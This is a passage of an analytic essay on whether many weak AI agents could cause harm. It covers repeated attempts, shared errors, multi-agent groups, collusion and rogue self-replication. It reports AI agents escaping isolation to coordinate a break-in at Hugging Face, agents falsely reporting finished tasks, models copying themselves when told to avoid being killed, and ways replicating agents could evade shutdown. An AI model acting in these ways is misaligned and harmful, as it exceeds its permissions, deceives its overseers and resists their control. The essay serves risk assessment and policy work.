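The table shows how many attempts are needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, with p still at 90 per cent. The cost assumes three minutes per step and the 8 to 34 cents an hour worked out above.

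| Steps | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 24 | $2 to $8 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 580 | $120 to $490 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 113,000 | $45,000 to $190,000 |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 4.2 billion | $3 billion to $14 billion |

Every 22 extra steps multiply the number of attempts needed by about ten. Running many copies is therefore an inexpensive way to make up for unreliability on tasks of moderate length, but it won't work on very long tasks, at least if each attempt has to start from the beginning.

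If an agent can check each step and redo it when it fails, three tries per step raise the chance of getting a step right from 90 to 99.9 per cent. A single agent then completes a 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time, with at most 300 tries in total. So an agent that can save its progress may be able to complete tasks that are too long for blind repetition.

Running attempts side by side also saves time, though with diminishing returns. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe a Microsoft Research system in which up to five teams of agents raced to finish the same task. Five teams typically finished about twice as fast as one, for about twice the computing cost, and were no less effective.

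### What repetition has achieved

The formula assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one model share its gaps in knowledge. If the model lacks a skill that the task requires in 40 per cent of cases, no number of copies can succeed in more than 60 per cent. An average success rate doesn't show how much extra copies would help. An agent that succeeds 12 per cent of the time might have a 12 per cent chance on every task, so that at least one of a hundred copies would almost always succeed. Or it might always succeed on 12 per cent of tasks and never on the rest, so that extra copies would add nothing.

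Real models fall between these extremes, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys*, an early large study of repeated attempts. They gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at math and programming problems and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. The models were weak even by 2024 standards. On a single attempt, the three main ones did worse than GPT-4o on every task. The last column below shows what the formula would predict if all problems were equally hard for the model.

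| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, repairing real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | Almost 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | Almost 100% |
| All Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) | 0% |

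With enough attempts, DeepSeek's weaker model beat the best single-attempt result on the software repairs at the time, which was 43 per cent, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated attempts with the weaker model could also be cheaper. With five attempts at each fault, the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6 per cent of the faults for $10.80 in total. With one attempt at each fault in the same scaffold, GPT-4o repaired 24.0 per cent for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7 per cent for $51.

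But the gains were far smaller than they would have been if the attempts had failed independently. If every fault had been equally hard for the DeepSeek model, 18 attempts would have repaired 95 per cent of them, but 250 attempts left 44 per cent unrepaired. Coverage often grew by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts rose tenfold, so each further gain of that size took about ten times as many attempts as the last. Pythia never solved a contest problem, probably because its training included less code, as Brown and colleagues suggest. Its result in mathematics may overstate its skill, because only the final answer counted and a model that small could sometimes have reached the right number by luck.

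GPT-4o's early plateau in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack fits this pattern. If the model had been able to perform the steps, but only unreliably, a larger computing budget should have kept helping.

### Knowing which attempt worked

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. When Brown and colleagues tested Meta's small model Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, its coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. They then tried to select the right answers automatically, without an answer key, by taking the most common answer, by using a second model to score the attempts, or by combining the two. With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent over the same range. Taking the most common answer fails when the correct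 one turns up only once in a thousand attempts.

Software is easier to check because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but the tests have to be good. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the software repairs had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. Leaving these out hardly changed their results.

This limit is weakest for someone misusing an agent when the result itself shows whether an attempt worked. A fraudster knows that a message worked when the money arrives, and an intruder knows that a password worked when the account opens. A recipe for a dangerous virus is harder to judge because someone has to test it in a laboratory. Each test takes time and materials, so a thousand candidate recipes may be little more useful than one. Repetition therefore adds most to harms such as fraud and account break-ins, which a skill ceiling already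 does least to prevent.

### Attempts that alert someone

A failed attempt at a mathematics problem uses only computing time. Outside a test, a failed attempt may alert someone or leave the agent in a worse position for the next one, for example if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file or sent a payment to the wrong account.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failure has a probability d of alerting a defender who then blocks all further attempts. If the copies try one after another, the chance that any succeeds is at most q / (q + (1 − q)d), however many copies are waiting. With q at 1 per cent and d at 10 per cent, that limit is about 9 per cent. The earlier formula would give 63 per cent for a hundred attempts and almost certain success for a thousand. If defenders notice only one failure in a hundred, the limit rises to about 50 per cent. So detecting failed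 attempts can protect people even when defenders can't prevent every success.

The protection disappears if all the copies act before anyone responds, or if each one approaches a different victim who doesn't warn the others. An operator with thousands of copies can do both, so fast detection is at least as important as accurate detection.

### Whether other models fill the gaps

An operator could try to cover one model's gaps by mixing in models from other companies. How much this helps depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

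*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly stated connection. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Weak models from different makers may therefore complement one another better than strong ones do, which slightly favours an operator who relies on many weak models.

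Consulting a second or third AI model can add little to a forecast's accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77 (0 means unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion). If k forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3. The study cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make a large crowd equivalent to between 3 and 10 independent forecasters. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research.

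However, averaging is the wrong test when one success is enough. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found only 160, little more than 1 per cent, that every model got wrong. If each model had an independent 20 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, all 37 would have been wrong on only about three. The models therefore share some gaps, although some of the 160 were faults in the test. Lucky guesses account for part of the low figure, since each question had ten options. Even so, a varied collection of models leaves few gaps if something reliably identifies the right answer.

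### When every copy makes the same mistake

Shared errors make repeated attempts less useful, and they also make ordinary deployment more dangerous. Suppose 100,000 offices use the same assistant, and a bank changes the format of its payment confirmations. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading the new format and paying a bill twice, about 100 offices would lose money. If all the copies read it the same way, there would be a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 100,000 offices lose money. The average number of mistakes is the same, but at $12,000 per bill, the independent errors would cost about $1.2 million, while the shared error, if it happened, would cost $1.2 billion. That could exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe if a court treated the payments as property damage from a single incident.

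The evidence that this would happen is indirect. The studies of shared errors compared answers to test questions, mostly across different models, and did not observe thousands of deployed copies. Copies of one model should share at least as many errors as models from different companies, since they have the same weights. But copies do not behave identically, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and each copy works with different files, instructions and customers. Randomness was the only source of variety in the experiments by Brown and colleagues. An unusual message in one person's inbox will usually mislead only one copy. The harm is worse when many copies meet the same change at once, such as a faulty update or a new format on a website they all use.

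Shared weaknesses also help attackers. A message that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others, and an attacker can search for such a message on a private copy, where nobody notices the failed attempts. One reason the ILOVEYOU worm spread so widely is that many offices ran Windows.

A developer who finds the flaw can at least correct every copy it controls with one update, which is impossible with 100,000 human secretaries. But an assessor who looks at only one assistant will underestimate the total risk. Even if failures are independent, a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident per task means about one accident a day when 100,000 copies each do ten tasks a day. A safety case for a weak agent would therefore need to state how many copies will run and what they have in common, and a regulator can't learn either from Aguirre's cap on connected computation.

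## Can a group of weak agents do what an expert can?

Repeated attempts help only if a single agent can sometimes complete the whole task. But when a group divides the work, each agent only has to complete its own part. An expert's two advantages over weak agents are knowing what to do and making few mistakes. So far, groups of weak agents have been much better at correcting mistakes than at supplying knowledge that all their members lack.

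### How a group can exceed its members

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report that may be too hard for any single agent. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue, and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then turns the results into a summary.

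Splitting the work can help even if all four agents are copies of one model. Language models become less reliable as they have to keep track of more text, and each agent sees only what its own part requires. Specialising helps more when the agents differ in what they can do, for example if only one can run code or one has extra training in reading accounts. Copies that differ only in their instructions all have the same knowledge.

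Members can also check one another's work. If an agent gets 10 per cent of its steps wrong and a checker catches 70 per cent of these mistakes, 3 per cent of the steps are still wrong. The checker will catch fewer if it has the same gaps as the agent.

Finally, several agents can do the same step separately and vote on the result. Brown and colleagues found that choosing the most common answer helped little on hard mathematics problems, because the right answer was often rare among the answers given. Voting works much better on steps so small that the right answer is almost always the most common one.

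### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined splitting and voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

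Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh agent. Each agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case for voting. The group then gets the step right with probability

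P = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and completes s steps in a row with probability P^s. The table applies this to an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time and to one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

| Lead required (k) | One step, p = 90% | 100 steps, p = 90% | 1,048,575 steps, p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 90% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 98.8% | 29% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.86% | 87% | 99.9% |
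| 4 | 99.98% | 98.5% | Over 99.99% |

If the winning answer must lead by four votes, the 90 per cent agent needs about five answers per step, or 500 for the 100-step task. Repeating the whole task without voting on each step would take 113,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, and someone would still have to recognise the successful one. The required lead also grows slowly, at 90 per cent by about one vote for every ninefold increase in the number of steps.

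Voting lowers accuracy when a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote has a 40 per cent chance of being right and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of getting the step right to 23 per cent.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is below expert level in general but made only about one mistake per thousand moves when its answers were short. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a three-vote lead would give the agents at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing. The researchers also threw away any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because either problem suggested the model had become confused. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move, but would have cost more for the whole puzzle.

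One step took 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that step, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If it had made this mistake more often than it read the peg correctly, voting would probably have selected the wrong answer and ruined the solution. Errors shared by all copies therefore limit voting, just as they limit repeated attempts.

A more important limit is that the researchers supplied the strategy. They told the agents to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. Following this strategy takes careful reading but no insight, and a short computer program could do it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how well agents execute a plan, separately from whether they can think of one.

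The puzzle is also unusually convenient in three other ways, none of which applies to an agent negotiating a contract. Its whole position fits in a few lines, every step has exactly one right answer, and the system can generate any number of answers before it moves a disk.

In a preliminary trial with the same model, agents had to split up the problem themselves. With enough voting, they multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers correctly about 95 per cent of the time. This is a step towards planning, but multiplication also breaks into well-known parts.

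The experiment suggests that weak agents can carry out a very long plan without error if someone has broken it into small enough steps. It did not test a plan that the agents could not have devised themselves, since it used the strategy that language models most often suggest when they are not given one. But weak agents could probably follow a harder plan if its steps were just as simple. That plan could come from a person, a manual or a stronger model, so a ceiling on the agents' own skill would not stop them from following it.

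### Which tasks gain from more agents

Most tasks do not split as neatly as the puzzle. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In some groups, the agents worked independently and a program joined their results. In others, they worked under a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. The nine models ranged from small ones, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the leading models of 2025. Each group had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

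The table gives average success rates across the models. The changes are relative to the single agent.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of group | Change, best group | Change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
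| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis gained most from using a group because different agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, each action depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A group gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any of them could have seen both at once. The group then used up its budget on messages.

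Even the best groups performed below expert level. The finance tasks are entry-level analyst work, and groups with a coordinator still failed more than a third of them.

Across all six kinds of task, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If so, weak agents have more to gain from working together than strong ones. But the statistical evidence for this threshold weakened under stricter tests, and groups did hardly better than single agents on the command-line tasks, even though single agents were well below the threshold there. Whether a task splits into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether a group will help.

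Checking members' work also made a difference. Groups that only joined their members' results together succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for groups with a coordinator, 47.7 per cent for groups that discussed as equals, and 46.6 per cent for single agents. Kim and colleagues report that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in the groups that only joined results and 4.4-fold in those with a coordinator, but these are estimates of the extra work that errors caused as they spread. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

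Giving single agents and groups equal budgets makes the comparison fair, but it probably understates what a group could do for someone willing to spend more. A single agent took 7 turns per task on average, a group with a coordinator took 28, and a group with both a coordinator and discussion took 44, so each member of a group had less of the budget left for its own work. At late-2026 prices, an operator could afford to give a group of weak agents ten times as much. The gains would not continue indefinitely, because messages multiply as a group grows. In a separate test with up to nine agents, groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that several other studies also found that gains level off or reverse as groups grow.

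Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the web task. For all three companies' models, groups with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than groups with a strong coordinator and weak workers. This complicates a rule that permits only weak agents, because a permitted assistant that can direct stronger services may achieve far more than a test of the assistant alone would suggest.

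These results bear on harmful tasks too. Researching thousands of possible fraud victims is easy to divide among agents, so a group should do it well. A long intrusion into a defended network is more like the Minecraft task, so groups of weak agents are probably still poor at it unless somebody gives them a plan whose steps they can check.

### Why groups fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Gonzalez, Stoica and colleagues, 2025) studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and found that groups often did little better than single agents. Six expert annotators helped sort the failures. The later conference version covers more than 1,600 records of agents at work and identifies 14 kinds of failure from a close analysis of 150 of those records. Annotators agreed well on how to classify the failures (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

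The failures fall into three categories. Some come from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Others arise between agents, such as when one withholds information or works from a different assumption. The rest are failures to check the result properly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, reports one breakdown in which about 42 per cent were due to design and 37 per cent to trouble between agents, which leaves about 21 per cent for checking. It adds that rewording the agents' instructions was not enough to fix the failures and that the systems needed deeper changes.

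Checking can also suppress a right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which criticism from other agents made a group abandon a correct minority view. In another case, agents at the end of a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence passed to them had any substance. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common these failures are.

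Weak models may also be unable to follow the group's rules. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case in which Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to use a prescribed format to recruit a team of agents. Format errors accounted for more than half of the failures on two of three tests. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding malformed answers and asking again, which takes little computation when each answer covers one small step.

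This evidence partly supports a lenient rule, because just putting weak agents together doesn't usually give the group an expert's abilities. It is less reassuring about future groups, since many of the failures come from how people designed the group, and a better design could remove them without making any member more skilled.

### General capability without a general agent

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind extend the argument from teams to whole networks. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform, and argue that it may emerge from many agents that each fall short of it. They call this a patchwork AGI. Developers usually expect AGI to arrive as one model, which they could test before release.

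The argument that a group of weak agents could match an expert starts from the unevenness of current systems, which can solve hard scientific problems and then fail at easy ones. Different agents have different gaps, tools and scaffolds. Customers also have reason to buy a cheap specialist rather than pay for the most capable model every time. If agents can find one another and communicate in a standard format, each can pass on the work it does badly. The network might then have few gaps left, even though no single agent is general.

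This could happen gradually as more agents join, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for assigning tasks. It might not need a central coordinator, since agents could buy skills from one another. The network could also include people. If agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

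The idea is plausible but unproven. Companies already work this way, and few of their employees could do everything the company does. But Kim and colleagues found that communication overhead grows faster than the size of the group, and that passing work around can make sequential tasks much harder. However, they tested small groups of general-purpose models rather than a large market of specialists, so neither paper settles the question. A network would also still lack any skill that its members can't supply, alone or in combination.

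Even a modest version of this would be a problem for a rule that grades each agent separately. An assessor can test four agents as a whole if a company sells them as one product, but if agents from different companies hire one another over the internet, the group has no developer to register it or write its safety case. Each maker could honestly claim a safe harbour because its own agent is weak or narrow. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole.

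Aguirre's cap on connected computation partly addresses this, since it counts agents that use one another's output together. But it limits how much they compute, and a skilled group of weak agents could stay far below it. Tomašev and colleagues would instead look for groups that regularly solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would also keep agents in closed markets, with verified identities and automatic brakes on sudden bursts of activity. They suggest that a group may be easier to govern than one powerful model, because overseers can regulate what passes between its members. This works only if overseers can see those exchanges and the agents have no other way to communicate.

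### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups can also do harm without becoming more capable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) identifies three ways this can happen: miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to act together; conflict, where their goals differ and they fail to cooperate; and collusion, where they cooperate in ways people don't want, such as fixing prices.

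Kim and colleagues measured how often agents in their groups miscoordinated by misreading messages, clashing over who should do what, or holding different beliefs about the state of the task. The rate was 1.8 per cent with a coordinator, 3.2 per cent when agents discussed as equals, and 12.4 per cent in the most complicated groups. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) documents failures of this kind in puzzles and planning tasks. For instance, agents misstated availability times or made moves in a spatial puzzle without confirming its layout with their partners.

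*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which five agents fished in a shared lake. The agents could talk before deciding how much to catch, and the fish would die out if the agents took too many. Two other versions used a shared pasture and a pollution problem. Across all three, all but the most capable of the 15 models failed to preserve the resource, and even the best, GPT-4o, preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. In these tests, being less capable made a group more dangerous to the resource it depended on. The models tested are close to the level that a lenient rule would permit.

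Collusion may need hardly any skill. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by Calvano and colleagues (2020), who let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs had no language or general competence, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level without sending one another messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a real case in which German petrol stations adopted pricing software. Economists found that in towns with two competing stations, profit margins rose only after both had adopted it. That is consistent with collusion, but the economists had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

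A cap on skill would therefore do little against price-fixing. Like fraud, though, price-fixing might never count as a catastrophe under California's law.

### Coordination that nobody planned

In most of these experiments, researchers assembled the group. There is less evidence about agents that form groups by themselves, and very little of it comes from weak models.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a live trial of six agents in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal assistants. The agents had email accounts and could run programs, edit their own instructions, and talk to people and each other on Discord, a chat service. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both models are too capable to count as weak, though the agents needed a lot of human help just to set up their email.

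Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to mislead them. Some agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information or falsely reported that they had finished tasks. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In one case, a researcher asked two agents to relay each other's messages, and they kept going for more than a week. The agents influenced one another in ways their owners had not intended, but people had started most of these episodes on purpose. The trial gives little evidence that agents would organise themselves to do harm.

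Moltbook is a more dramatic example, but it is poor evidence of spontaneous coordination. This online forum opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post on while people watched. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion and to be discussing how to hide their conversations from people. But the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Owners could also tell their agents what to write. Nobody knows how capable most of the models behind the posts were.

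The clearest case involved frontier agents, not weak ones. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack from 11 to 13 July that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

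This does not show that weak agents could break into such a company. GPT-4o's results in the AI Security Institute's simulated attack suggest they would fail at most of the work, and the studies of failed groups suggest they would also coordinate less well.

The breach is better evidence about whether copies act separately. OpenAI meant to test 1,200 agents in isolation, but a large group of them worked together. Leaving a message where other agents can read it takes far less skill than breaking into a company, so weak agents might well work together too if they had a shared place to write. A safety case that treats 100,000 office assistants as independent could therefore be wrong, even if each assistant had passed its own test. About 500 of OpenAI's agents did not join the attack, so a shared channel doesn't make every agent act alike. But a group of weak agents could divide up a search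 for victims, or repeat elsewhere whatever had worked for one of them, without every member taking part.

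## Can weak agents spread and persist outside anyone's control?

The overpowering argument assumes that people can stop an agent wherever it is running. A company can easily shut down an agent on its own servers, but that does little good if the agent has already copied itself to machines that nobody responsible controls. Researchers use the term "rogue replication" for AI agents making and sustaining copies of themselves outside any person's or organisation's control. Such agents could persist without outwitting anyone if they made copies faster than people removed them. Computer worms already do this, and they have no intelligence.

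### Copying a model or copying an agent's files

An agent can replicate by copying its model's weights to another computer and running them there. It can also copy only the files that distinguish it from other agents, and keep using a model that someone else hosts. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay by eggsyntax, is about this second method, which takes fewer resources. In a scaffold such as OpenClaw, those files total about 50 kilobytes of text, and anyone can download the scaffold for free.

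The table compares the two ways, assuming two bytes per weight and a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second.

| What the agent copies | Size | Upload time | What the copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own files | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | Almost any server, and access to a hosted model |
| A small model (27 billion weights) | 54 gigabytes | 12 hours | A high-end graphics processor |
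| A large model (500 billion weights) | 1 terabyte | 9 days | Several data-centre chips |

In the essay's harmless example, a woman asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to set up the server, copies its files across and starts a second agent with the same personality and much the same aims. eggsyntax thinks current models can easily do the technical steps. The copy becomes a problem when the owner stops paying attention, or when it runs somewhere that no person controls.

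Copying weights is much harder for an agent that runs on a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5. The model's developer guards the weights, so the agent would have to steal them, move an enormous file unnoticed and find expensive hardware to run the model on. An agent that runs on published weights doesn't have to steal them, but it still needs the hardware.

If an agent copies only the files, however, the copy has to call a hosted model at every step. It stops working if the model's provider refuses its requests and no other provider accepts them.

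### From a foothold to a large population

METR worked out how a few stray agents might become many in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). The agents would have to get through five stages:

1. They gain a foothold, meaning that at least one copy runs outside anyone's control.
2. They earn money.
3. They use the money to acquire computing power.
4. They run more copies, which earn more money.
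5. They survive when people try to shut them down.

For the second stage, METR looked at email fraud in which criminals pose as a company's executive or supplier and ask for a payment. It estimated that agents with 5 per cent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the late-2026 prices worked out earlier, a copy of a small model costs 8 to 34 cents an hour to run, or about $700 to $3,000 a year. Even $100 million would keep roughly 34,000 to 143,000 copies running all year.

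METR saw no decisive barrier to agents spreading on a large scale outside anyone's control. But its revenue figure assumes that agents would win a certain share of the market, and doesn't show that they could. They would compete with human criminals who can use the same models or better ones, and banks and companies would respond to a sudden wave of fraud.

METR's staff disagreed about how dangerous agents would be if they were only just able to replicate, and METR decided to give this threshold lower priority. The disagreement applies to weak agents because any that could replicate would probably be only just able to. METR's decision is some evidence that other dangers deserve attention first, but it doesn't show that METR considers this one harmless.

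### How far models have got

The AI Security Institute has tested the stages separately. Its RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in April 2025, contains 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four categories: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy to run on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. Black and colleagues counted a model as successful if any of ten attempts worked. By this generous standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks.

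Models could rent computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Aguirre places Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predecessor at about average human level, so these results come from models near the top of the range that a lenient rule might permit.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives follow-up results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, whereas by the summer of 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The early model was presumably GPT-4 or something close to it, so the low score is more relevant to weak agents.

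By late 2025 the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at getting copies to run and keeping them running. The institute still thought them unlikely to succeed in the real world, because the tests are simplified and a real attempt must complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The institute found no evidence that models had tried to replicate without being prompted.

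Some much smaller models have copied themselves when told to protect themselves. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University, and his colleagues tested 32 models, and that 11 replicated after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". The models that worried the researchers included some with relatively limited abilities and only 14 billion weights. This is better evidence about weak agents than most results from 2026, but a prompt like that is close to an instruction to replicate.

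Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models could break into other computers and start working copies there. The computers had security flaws that the researchers had planted. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports these success rates:

| Model that did the work | Model that it installed | Success rate |
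|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

The best success rate a year earlier was only 6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The 81 per cent rate comes from a frontier model, so it is little evidence of what weak agents can do. It also doesn't mean that Claude copied itself, since Claude's weights are not public.

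The smaller Qwen model, from Alibaba, is more relevant because it was probably well below expert level at this task. It failed two times in three on computers meant to be easy targets. Yet in one run it spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The researchers ended the run while the last copy was still working. A low success rate is not much protection if each copy can try many targets. At 33 per cent, three attempts produce one new copy on average. But outside the laboratory, the agent would also have to find computers with a suitable graphics processor and an opening it could use, and perhaps avoid someone watching the network. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known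 kinds of attack than about agents getting out of control on their own.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether small models could spread through cheap household devices instead. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the researchers focused on models with up to 30 billion weights. Qwen3.5-9B set itself up on eight of nine classes of hardware. Google's Gemma 4 26B was too big for any single device, so the researchers split it across fifteen. Only GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that is probably too capable to count as weak, completed the cycle from intrusion to the next copy, and it did so on simulated devices with no protection.

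Spreading this way would also be slow. The 9-billion-weight model took 28 to 51 hours just to get itself running on a device, and the larger one took 71 to 150. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not publicly demonstrated a model that spreads by itself among real consumer devices in ordinary use. But its researchers think some models may be only months from being able to do this, according to 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026). They add that such a model would be hard to stop because there would be no central point from which to switch it off.

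### Who could cut them off

Agents that copy only their files are easier to stop, because they rely on other people's services. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes four main ways to stop them. Companies that rent out servers can shut down the agents' servers. Companies that host models can refuse the agents' requests. Banks and payment services can freeze their money, although cryptocurrency makes this harder. Programmers can exploit flaws in the agents' software to disable them.

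All four depend on someone noticing the agents. A copy that commits no obvious crime looks like any other small web service that calls a language model. If it runs on a distributed network instead of an ordinary company's server, there may be nobody to ask for a shutdown. A project called Moltbunker has advertised such a network for AI agents. eggsyntax thinks it is probably a scam, but a working equivalent could appear within a year or so.

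The main disagreement is about how much control model providers have. In early 2026, eggsyntax thought that only the most capable models could support long-running agents. A handful of companies sold access to those models, so they could in principle have stopped most replicating agents by refusing to serve them. But a weaker agent that needs only GPT-4's abilities can now get them from many providers, or from published weights that anyone can run, so no single company could cut it off.

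So far, open models, which an agent can easily replace, have mostly been too unreliable to keep it running, and the more capable models have had owners who can refuse service. This protection weakens as open models improve. In late 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a skill that only a few companies can offer today will be available to anyone within a year. A ban on expert-level agents wouldn't stop weaker agents from spreading if replication turned out to require less than expert-level skill.

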